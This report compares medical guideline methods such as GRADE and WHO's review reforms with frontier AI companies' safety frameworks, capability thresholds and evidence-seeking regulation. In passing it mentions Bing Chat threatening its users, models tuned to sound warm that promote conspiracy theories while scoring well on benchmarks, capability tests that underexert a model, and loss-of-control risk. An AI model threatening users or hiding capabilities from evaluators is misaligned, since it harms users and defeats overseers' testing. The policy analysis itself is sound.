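# Using Clinical Guideline Methods to Write Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

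## How medical guidelines are made, and what AI safety frameworks are

A clinical practice guideline is a panel's recommendations for patient care, based on a review of the evidence. A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Medicine has rules for how to grade evidence, who may sit on the panel, how to handle conflicts of interest, and how outsiders should appraise the guideline. This report examines what those rules would change if they governed AI companies' safety frameworks and AI standards, and where they would fail because the evidence is thin. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to apply the whole method to a frontier framework, so the comparison starts with how each kind of document is made.

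### How a guideline comes about

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) dates the modern guideline to a 1992 report from the Institute of Medicine, the American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. Developers begin by deciding who will use the guideline and what it will cover. They usually pick conditions that are common or costly, that kill or disable people early, and that doctors treat in widely varying ways. They also look for evidence that medical care can affect the outcome. This last criterion matters for the comparison with AI because it screens out many thinly studied topics before a panel meets. A rare condition can still qualify, and the paper gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the right care makes the difference between a normal life and a catastrophic outcome.

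The panel then turns its topic into focused questions, each with four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparator and a set of outcomes. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) uses the World Health Organization's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 as a running example. The population is patients with severe or critical COVID-19, the intervention is the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib, the comparator is standard care, and the outcomes include death and the need for a ventilator. Leaving out any part makes the advice hard to use. For example, another panel recommended the antiviral remdesivir for COVID-19 without specifying how ill the patient should be.

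The comparator has to be something a doctor might do instead, which rules out a placebo even where the trials used one. The outcomes have to matter to patients. A drug that raises blood oxygen without prolonging life or easing breathlessness has improved only a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what the patient cares about. Researchers like surrogates because they allow shorter and smaller trials. When a panel has no other evidence, it should name the outcome that the surrogate replaces and say that the effect on that outcome is uncertain.

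The next step is a systematic review, in which reviewers search for every study that bears on the question, using a method they set out in advance. For baricitinib, the reviewers pooled four randomized trials with 10,815 patients. Out of every 1,000 patients, 110 died with the drug and 130 without it, or 20 fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 8 to 30 fewer). Reviewers then rate how certain the evidence is, most often with GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. The baricitinib reviewers rated the evidence on deaths high and the evidence on ventilation moderate, because the ventilation estimate was imprecise.

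To turn numbers like these into advice, the panel has to weigh benefits against harms and burdens, and judge how patients would value each. Eccles and colleagues call this the social process of guideline making, as opposed to the technical process of reviewing studies, and warn that bias in either can spoil the recommendation. Each recommendation has a direction, for or against, and a strength. It is strong if nearly everyone who understood the evidence would follow it, and conditional if many would not. The COVID-19 panel strongly recommended corticosteroids for severe and critical cases, and strongly recommended against giving anyone the antiviral combination lopinavir-ritonavir.

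Outsiders can usually comment before the text is final. Some panels circulate drafts, and some hold an open forum where patients, insurers, manufacturers and professional societies can object or bring evidence, after which the panel deliberates in private. After publication, new evidence can make a guideline outdated. The European Society of Cardiology's 2021 heart failure guideline did not recommend a class of drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for one common form of the disease. Trials published just after the guideline's cut-off date showed with high certainty that these drugs keep such patients out of hospital. Lima and colleagues note that the society had not changed its advice as of February 2023.

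### The eight standards of 2011

Many guidelines skipped much of this. Lima and colleagues name the recurring faults: panels made recommendations without a systematic review, dealt poorly with conflicts of interest, and neglected patients' values and preferences. Three of the four appraisals they cite for this date from between 2000 and 2010. The US Congress had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine to study how best to develop guidelines, and in 2011 the Institute published *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, with eight standards for anyone who writes one. In short form:

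1. Developers publish how they made the guideline and who paid for it.
2. Panel members declare their interests before they join, and members with conflicts are at most a minority.
3. The panel is balanced and draws on several disciplines, and it includes patients or their representatives.
4. The panel works from systematic reviews that themselves meet set standards.
5. For each recommendation the panel explains its reasoning, rates the evidence and states how strong the recommendation is.
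6. Each recommendation specifies the action and the circumstances, and strong ones use wording that lets others check compliance.
7. Outside reviewers from all the affected groups comment on the draft, and so can the public.
8. Developers date the guideline, watch for new studies and revise it when the evidence shifts.

Despite these standards, Lima and colleagues still often find major limitations in guidelines, though they see improvement in recent years. One of their examples used the vocabulary of graded evidence without giving readers a way to check the grades, and an AI company could easily do the same. This 2020 European guideline on bedside ultrasound for critically ill children named several respected methods, including GRADE and the appraisal tool AGREE. It rated the evidence behind 28 of its 39 recommendations as moderate. Yet it cited only seven randomized trials, all on using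 ultrasound to place central catheters, and included no summary of the evidence that would let readers check the ratings.

### What AI companies publish

Safety frameworks are much newer than medical guidelines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

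Most frameworks follow the same reasoning. The company imagines how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. It uses this threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. It then tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds protections against misuse and tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Many companies commit to stopping if these protections fall short.

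METR found that all twelve policies included safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven included security for model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a company can pass its own test by making little effort to find out what the model can do.

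OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers a few "tracked categories" of capability, with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

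Several of these companies' thresholds contain most of the parts of a medical question, though none is written as one. The table sorts the wording of three thresholds for chemical and biological weapons into the categories guideline makers use. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's framework as METR quotes it. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

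| Threshold | Population | Outcome | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | They can create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | It can develop and deploy a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |

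The comparators differ, which changes how much help a model is judged to add. A model no more helpful than the best of 2023 adds nothing against Anthropic's baseline but may add a good deal against the other two. Anthropic states no comparator for its separate threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with basic technical training. A guideline panel would have to choose a comparator before looking at any studies.

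Companies are even less precise about how they decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds that should trigger before a model reaches the critical level, but it says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide. Its recommendations therefore call for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

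Security recommendations are more concrete. Google DeepMind uses a security scale from the research institute RAND and recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its own AI research teams.

The frameworks vary greatly in how much detail they give about governance. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Google DeepMind describes its governance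 structure in a single paragraph that names no officer or committee.

These texts also change fast. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026, and its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists three earlier versions since May 2024. OpenAI's Version 2 dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was working on a replacement. The frameworks don't share the heart failure guideline's problem of slowness, but a reader often cannot tell whether new evidence prompted a revision.

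### What California requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and made frameworks a legal requirement for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. METR quotes the law as requiring these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to matters including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response and internal governance.

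The first item on the statute's list is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Something like guideline methods could enter safety frameworks through this requirement, because every large developer would have to address a recognized method for weighing safety evidence. But the statute requires developers to describe an approach without naming a standard they must adopt, so a developer that candidly described a modest approach and then kept to it would seem to comply. The Institute of Medicine's standards go further, with rules on what a panel must do before it may recommend anything. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little way in the same direction by having signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

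The companies that the law regulates also did much to shape it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) considers meeting such rules a low bar. It released a template framework, drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from SB 53, and stated that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

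Two of the leading companies have since separated their legal compliance documents from their main policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including internal ones that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Anyone applying guideline methods to a company's "framework" would have to say which document they mean, because the one written for the regulator may leave out the company's more ambitious plans.

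### How a standard differs from a framework

Safety frameworks also differ from formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), under which the drafters of a standard must reach consensus, a recognized body must approve the text, and its rules or guidance must be meant for many users to apply repeatedly. A safety framework meets none of those conditions, because one company writes it, the company's own leadership approves it, and it applies to the company's own models.

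A standard is not binding by itself. It gains force when a legislature refers to it, when customers demand certification, or when trade rules push governments towards it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that follows the European standards now in preparation will be presumed to comply with the law. Without such pressure, companies have little reason to adopt a safety standard. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that uptake was low, with few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization. Uptake is low partly because standards compete with documents that serve a similar purpose but skip the formal procedure, such as technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

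Standards resemble clinical guidelines more than frameworks do in one respect, which is that people from many organizations negotiate a text for others to use. But consensus among participants is a different test from a review of the evidence, and outsiders can see little of the process. Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies have no public record of who proposed a standard or helped draft it. Meeting the Institute of Medicine's first standard for guidelines, transparency, would already be a considerable change. Roberts and Ziosi also doubt that the established bodies can keep pace with the newest AI systems. They would have these bodies concentrate on well-understood problems while newer, more agile institutions write the detailed technical specifications.

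### Who writes the rules, and for whom

The most important difference is that a guideline panel writes rules for others. Thousands of doctors who had no part in the drafting will read its recommendations, and they can ignore a guideline they do not trust. Lima and colleagues pose six questions to help them decide. Panels are never fully detached from their subject, since many members treat the disease in question, and Eccles and colleagues cite a review in which specialists who perform a procedure tended to approve of it for more uses than others did. But no panel member can rewrite a recommendation because it is inconvenient to follow.

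Each company writes its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two officers decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its revision log and explained the change by saying that a rushed evaluation can miss what a model is able to do. That reason is sensible and may well be right, but Anthropic judged it and set the new deadline without needing any outsider to agree.

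The parts of these documents that address the whole industry come closest to being guidelines. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are meant for every frontier developer. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included both the company's own plans and more demanding recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals might take the lead. It adds that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

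## The case for using guideline methods in AI safety

If third parties are to decide which safety arguments are good enough, as Anthropic suggests, they will need a shared way to judge evidence. Twenty researchers in AI and public policy argued in *Science* in July 2025 that AI policy does not yet have one. They distinguished certification, which is deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible, from synthesis, which is reviewing many pieces that may conflict. They called the processes for both "nascent" in AI and gave GRADE as an example of what a mature field uses. They did not propose grading the evidence behind companies' safety frameworks, so doing that would extend their argument.

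### What AI policy lacks

The International AI Safety Report is an ambitious synthesis of the evidence, and its 2025 edition had 96 expert authors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. The report used expert judgment to select sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, whereas GRADE rates the whole body of evidence on each outcome. The report found clear evidence that AI already causes some harms, such as scams and privacy violations. It found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts' predictions about these risks diverged widely. Frontier safety frameworks deal mostly with these less certain risks.

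Work on mitigations is at an even earlier stage. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories, including governance and technical security. A guideline panel would treat this catalogue as a list of interventions and then ask how certain it can be that each one works.

The *Science* group wanted governments to help produce the missing evidence because of the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench useless measures and waiting may leave society exposed. They proposed encouraging testing before release and having testers disclose whether the developer paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. They also proposed protecting outside researchers, who may break a company's terms of service by testing its safeguards. Finally, they wanted better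 tracking of harm after release, since nobody had settled who must report an incident or what counts as one.

Two of their other proposals come closer to guideline making. They noted that other fields have structured ways for experts to reach consensus and that, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically explored these for AI. They also favored if-then protocols, which set out in advance how to respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on the response. A capability threshold is already such a rule, though usually one company has written both the condition and the response.

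The group knew that demands for evidence can serve as an excuse for doing nothing, and cited the tobacco industry's use of inconclusive studies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this objection much more forcefully in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

### What happened at the World Health Organization

Advocates of guideline methods have a good precedent in the World Health Organization (WHO), which used to write recommendations much as AI companies write frameworks now. Its 1951 regulations relied on expert opinion. In 2003 it approved internal "Guidelines for WHO Guidelines" that called for systematic reviews instead. *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007) examined what WHO departments were doing in practice.

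The researchers interviewed department directors or their delegates between September 2003 and February 2004. Sixteen of the departments issued recommendations, in close to 180 reports a year. The researchers also read four clinical guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They chose clinical topics because these were the most likely to have good evidence.

Nearly every department convened experts, but only a few directors mentioned commissioning systematic reviews, and only one reported grading the evidence. None reported using the 2003 rules. Three of the four guidelines had no section on methods, and none explicitly tied its recommendations to evidence. One director said that meetings tended to settle on the lowest common denominator or on the views of a "strong" person. Another, asked about possible harms, answered: "No harms are likely, since the recommendations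 were made by the top experts." The timing was a little unfair to WHO, since the four guidelines dated from 1997 to 2003 and the new rules had only just come out. But four directors could not name anything about their process that needed improving.

The study appeared in *The Lancet*, whose editor, Richard Horton, called it "a pretty seismic event" (ITN, 2007). WHO responded by setting up a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside advisers. The committee re-established written standards, which WHO publishes as a handbook, and adopted GRADE. It expects to review each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication.

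Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, measured the difference. They took ten guidelines that the committee had approved and matched each with an older one from the same department on a similar topic. At least two assessors scored every guideline with AGREE II, a 23-item instrument for judging how well developers made and reported a guideline. Average scores rose in all six areas:

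| Area | Before the committee | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 62.2% | 80.4% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 49.8% | 61.2% |
| Rigor of development | 30.7% | 68.3% |
| Clarity of presentation | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| Applicability | 49.1% | 61.6% |
| Editorial independence | 20.9% | 73.6% |

Seven of the ten pairs improved on almost every criterion, while three barely improved or got worse. The team also scored three recent documents that had not gone through the committee, and these did about as badly as the old guidelines. That suggests the committee helped, but the study had no control group and the assessors could see when each guideline came out. AGREE II also does not measure whether the advice was right. A smaller study, *Appraisal of WHO Guidelines in Maternal Health*, covered four guidelines from 2007 to 2011. The most recent ones scored high, though they could have done more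 to include different stakeholders' views and to explain the funder's role.

Some staff disliked the reform, and one director told Sinclair and colleagues that the process was a "monstrous bureaucracy". Some departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a policy brief or a meeting report. An AI company that already keeps several safety documents could do something similar. Other staff thought GRADE suited clinical questions but were unsure about using it for advice on health systems, or where the evidence was very weak. Sinclair and colleagues, who had used GRADE, blamed poor understanding of the method more than the method itself. One group had used GRADE for a health systems guideline and thought it made the recommendations clearer.

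From 2003 to 2007, WHO had good rules that its departments largely ignored. The departments improved after WHO created a body that could hold up publication. This may be the most useful part of the history for AI. An AI company that announced it was adopting GRADE, with nobody outside to check, would be in roughly the same position as WHO in 2003.

### Grading outside medicine

AI safety has few randomized trials, and its studies measure very different things. Several other technical fields with the same problems have still borrowed from GRADE.

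Software engineers began trying out medicine's systems for grading evidence in 2008, when Dyba and Dingsoyr applied them to research on agile development, a way of building software in short cycles, in *Strength of Evidence in Systematic Reviews in Software Engineering*. They thought the most relevant systems were those that take account of observational and qualitative studies. In GRADE, observational studies start at low certainty, and a review can move them up if the evidence is unusually strong or down if it has serious flaws. *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* (2021) gave its evidence on ways to help women take part a starting grade of "low" because the studies were observational. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering reviews, gives an example of a simpler scale that just counts serious problems. Evidence with none is strong, evidence with one is medium,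 evidence with two or three is low, and evidence with four or more is very low.

It is unclear how widely software engineering reviews use GRADE. *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* describes it as widely used in the field's reviews, but Matsubara and Conte (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, report that very few reviews assess the strength of their evidence. They also argue that software engineers adopted GRADE's method for rating evidence but not its method for turning those ratings into recommendations.

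To demonstrate the other half, they invented a panel that must decide whether software teams should program in pairs. The panel compares pair programming with programming alone on duration, effort and quality. One member declares a conflict of interest because his organization sells training in pair programming. The panel makes only a discretionary recommendation, the equivalent of a conditional one, because some organizations will not accept the extra effort. It also lists further research, such as measuring whether pairing helps new staff learn.

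The example was easy to construct, but using the method in practice would require institutions that software engineering does not have. Doctors can get guidelines from WHO or specialist societies. Matsubara and Conte suggest that professional associations could convene panels for software, but add that the field would first have to work out which decisions practitioners face and which outcomes matter to them. For example, managers may judge quality by customer satisfaction, while developers may judge it by how easy the code is to maintain. Frontier AI would need the same groundwork.

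Cybersecurity researchers have had to change GRADE more. Like GRADE, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) separates the quality of evidence from the strength of advice and records a reason for every rating. But it drops GRADE's criteria for lowering a grade, because they depend on studies measuring comparable outcomes. In cybersecurity, one study may report a detector's accuracy and another the time an attacker needs to break in. The review instead uses three confidence labels of its own. It labels a claim "limited" if, for example, only one study supports it or the evidence comes from a materially different population. Many claims about AI and weapons would probably get that label, since researchers cannot recruit terrorists and have to test other people instead.

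A machine learning review suggests what strict grading might show about AI safety evidence. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that decide how much computation to spend on each input. It used five GRADE criteria: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective reporting. Claims that one family of methods outperforms another started at low certainty, partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines. After grading, every such claim was rated low or very low certainty. These were claims about performance, which are much easier to test than claims about catastrophe.

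### An evidence ladder for AI

A simpler idea is to rank kinds of testing and require a higher rank when the stakes are higher. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels for AI systems that make judgments about people, such as tools that screen job applicants or flag welfare fraud.

| Level | What has happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lab tests and anecdotes | The creators tested the system on curated or past data | Whether it works for real people in varied conditions |
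| 2. Simulation and historical validation | The creators checked it on held-out data or past cases | Long-term behavior, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3. Independent audit | Outside experts examined its performance and the claims for it | How it behaves inside real institutions |
| 4. Monitored field trial | A limited group used it, with a real option to withdraw it | Whether the results hold in other places and over time |
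| 5. Certification | A regulator or standards body approved it and keeps monitoring it | Continuing review is meant to cover this |

A product recommendation that users can ignore needs only level 1 or 2. A hiring tool needs an independent audit and then a monitored trial. In the paper's example, an employer tries the tool in two business units for six months and pauses it if any group's selection rate falls below an agreed level for two consecutive weeks. Systems that decide welfare eligibility or credit limits, where mistakes are hard to reverse, must go on to level 5.

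The ladder is easy to understand, and a company could publish its current level right away. But it ranks tests by type and has no built-in way to mark down a bad one, so a careless audit outranks a careful lab study. GRADE would let reviewers lower the audit's rating. The fourth level also fits frontier risks poorly. An employer can switch off a hiring tool, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, or undo an epidemic it helped start.

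*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses two hierarchies of evidence instead of one. The first ranks evidence by internal validity, which is whether a model's behavior comes from its intended design rather than a confounding factor. The second ranks it by external validity, which is whether the behavior holds up in actual use. The paper is about bias, but the distinction is useful for dangerous capabilities too. A company can carefully test whether students with a chatbot write better laboratory plans and still know little about what a determined group could do with it over a year.

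### What the methods would add

The most plausible benefit of guideline methods is that readers could see how a company reached its decision. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) describes GRADE as a transparent framework, which is a more modest claim than calling it objective. A panel's judgments are partly subjective, like Google DeepMind's, but a panel that uses GRADE has to write them down. If two panels grade the same studies differently, a reader can therefore find where they disagree. For example, one panel may have lowered its rating for indirectness when the other did not.

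Each rule would then come with a reason that others could check. Anthropic gave a reason for lengthening its evaluation interval, but a guideline panel would also have had to cite evidence for that reason, rate the evidence, and weigh the reason against the risk of leaving a fast-improving model untested for longer.

Guideline methods would also make companies easier to compare, but only if the companies first agreed on what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organizations do not agree on the meaning of "uplift", a central term in the debate about AI and weapons. RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI used it for differences between versions of a model. Researchers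 cannot pool results that measure such different things. The paper offers 33 guidelines for such trials, which draw partly on medicine's reporting standards. These include keeping the model version constant during a trial and watching for members of the control group who use AI anyway.

Grading would also show how little some reassuring results prove. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, applies a standard statistical rule from those trials to tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose each team that tries to misuse a model has a probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that *n* independent teams all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So to be 95% confident that fewer than one team in 1,000 could succeed, a company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. At $1 million per attempt,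 the physician's figure for well-funded attackers, those attempts would cost about $3 billion.

By the same formula, ten failed attempts would rule out only success rates above about 26%. No company is likely to pay for 3,000 attempts, and a panel would not necessarily ask for that many. But the panel would have to lower its rating of the evidence because the estimate is imprecise, and say which studies would raise the rating most.

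## The case against waiting for graded evidence

A panel that says which studies would raise its rating still has to decide what developers should do until those studies are done, while companies keep releasing more capable models. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should not make all regulation wait for strong evidence, and that waiting can stop the evidence from ever appearing. If they are right, medicine's methods could do harm in AI, because a company or legislator could cite a low grade as a reason to do nothing.

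### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, attributes the evidence dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore risk adopting useless or even harmful policies if they act early, and leaving dangers unchecked if they wait.

The difficulty is partly scientific, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The difficulty is also one of access. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to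 themselves. Tests may improve with time, but companies will not disclose more unless they have a reason to.

Lawmaking adds more delay, since major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

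That advice leaves open what governments should do instead of waiting. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their contributors disagree on the question. The writing group included Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued at length against costly rules based on speculative risks. Kapoor's usual co-author, Arvind Narayanan, was a senior adviser.

### How the evidence gets skewed

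Casper and colleagues wrote in response to calls for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of what there is to know.

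One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody came to harm, but researchers wanted to know which technical and management decisions had led to this behavior. Microsoft fixed the problems and never published a report on them.

Another bias comes from what is easy to measure. Developers can readily train a model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group. The model may still associate that group with unflattering ideas, which is harder to detect and so easier to neglect. Safety benchmarks can also mislead. A systematic study that Casper and colleagues cite found that many of them mostly tracked a model's general capabilities.

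It is also easier to find evidence for harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A review of the shuttle's record just before the tenth launch would have found direct evidence of benefit and none of disaster.

It also matters who does the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found that they stressed technical performance far more than ethical principles or users' rights.

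Casper and colleagues conclude from this that a high bar for evidence will lead to systematic neglect of risks that are hidden, hard to measure or new, and that the bar can perpetuate itself. For example, if legislators refuse to make companies report incidents until someone shows that serious incidents are common, they may never see the evidence, because it is in the companies' own records.

Companies also have a legal reason not to put safety concerns in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help an opposing lawyer win a lawsuit. A company's files may therefore contain little evidence of danger because its staff have learned not to write it down.

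### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules improve understanding.

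They list 15 goals for "evidence-seeking" regulation, none of which requires lawmakers to decide beforehand which risk is most serious. Three examples show how they would work:

- **Registration.** Developers tell a government body about each frontier system, including those they use only internally, so that officials know which systems exist.
- **Independent risk assessment.** An outside assessor examines the system and reports what access it had, which methods it used and what it found.
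- **Incident reporting.** Developers document serious incidents and report them promptly, which would have covered a case like Bing Chat if the law counted it as serious.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 goals. None fully required independent assessment, and only Brazil and the European Union fully required incident reporting. The United States had fully met only one goal, by setting up a government AI safety institute. Several jurisdictions have since introduced rules on transparency and incidents. In California, for example, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, which mostly sets out what companies must publish and report.

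Casper and colleagues think the burdens are small. If a registration threshold covers a company it shouldn't, that company fills in some unnecessary paperwork. This is convincing for registration but less so for independent assessment, which could delay a release and requires a company to let outsiders examine its most valuable product. They respond that the largest developers have already promised to do risk assessments. They also address the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, arguing that if it does, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

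It is less certain that the new rules will produce useful evidence. Bengio and colleagues say the rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be in practice. A strict reviewer would therefore give a low grade to the claim that evidence-seeking rules work, and legislators who insisted on high grades would reject these rules too.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues support their warning with history by printing three unattributed quotations and inviting the reader to guess which one is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action against tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In a 2024 letter to Newsom about AI, Lofgren and her colleagues complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical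 risks".

They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. After leaving, he wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

These precedents show that an industry can keep asking for more evidence long after there is enough to justify action. They are a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, and AI companies plainly could. But they do not show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating the people they quote as a single camp. They also do not show that the feared AI disasters are likely. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were correct, but a fair test would also count warnings that turned out to be wrong.

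The evidence was also different. In 1964, the year before the doctor's testimony, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That conclusion relied heavily on observational studies, which start at low certainty in GRADE, but the effect was so large that reviewers could have raised the rating. Honest grading would therefore have made the industry's position harder to defend.

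Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that such predictions prompted people to check. This supports rules that make people look for AI harms. But climate scientists could derive their predictions from the physics of greenhouse gases, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

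### The case against acting on speculation

The lack of such a theory is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask what could justify a claim such as a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but point out that governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for and spend little on some, such as alien invasion.

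Forecasters have neither similar past events nor a reliable model to help them estimate the risk of human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. For AI, forecasters must rely on personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

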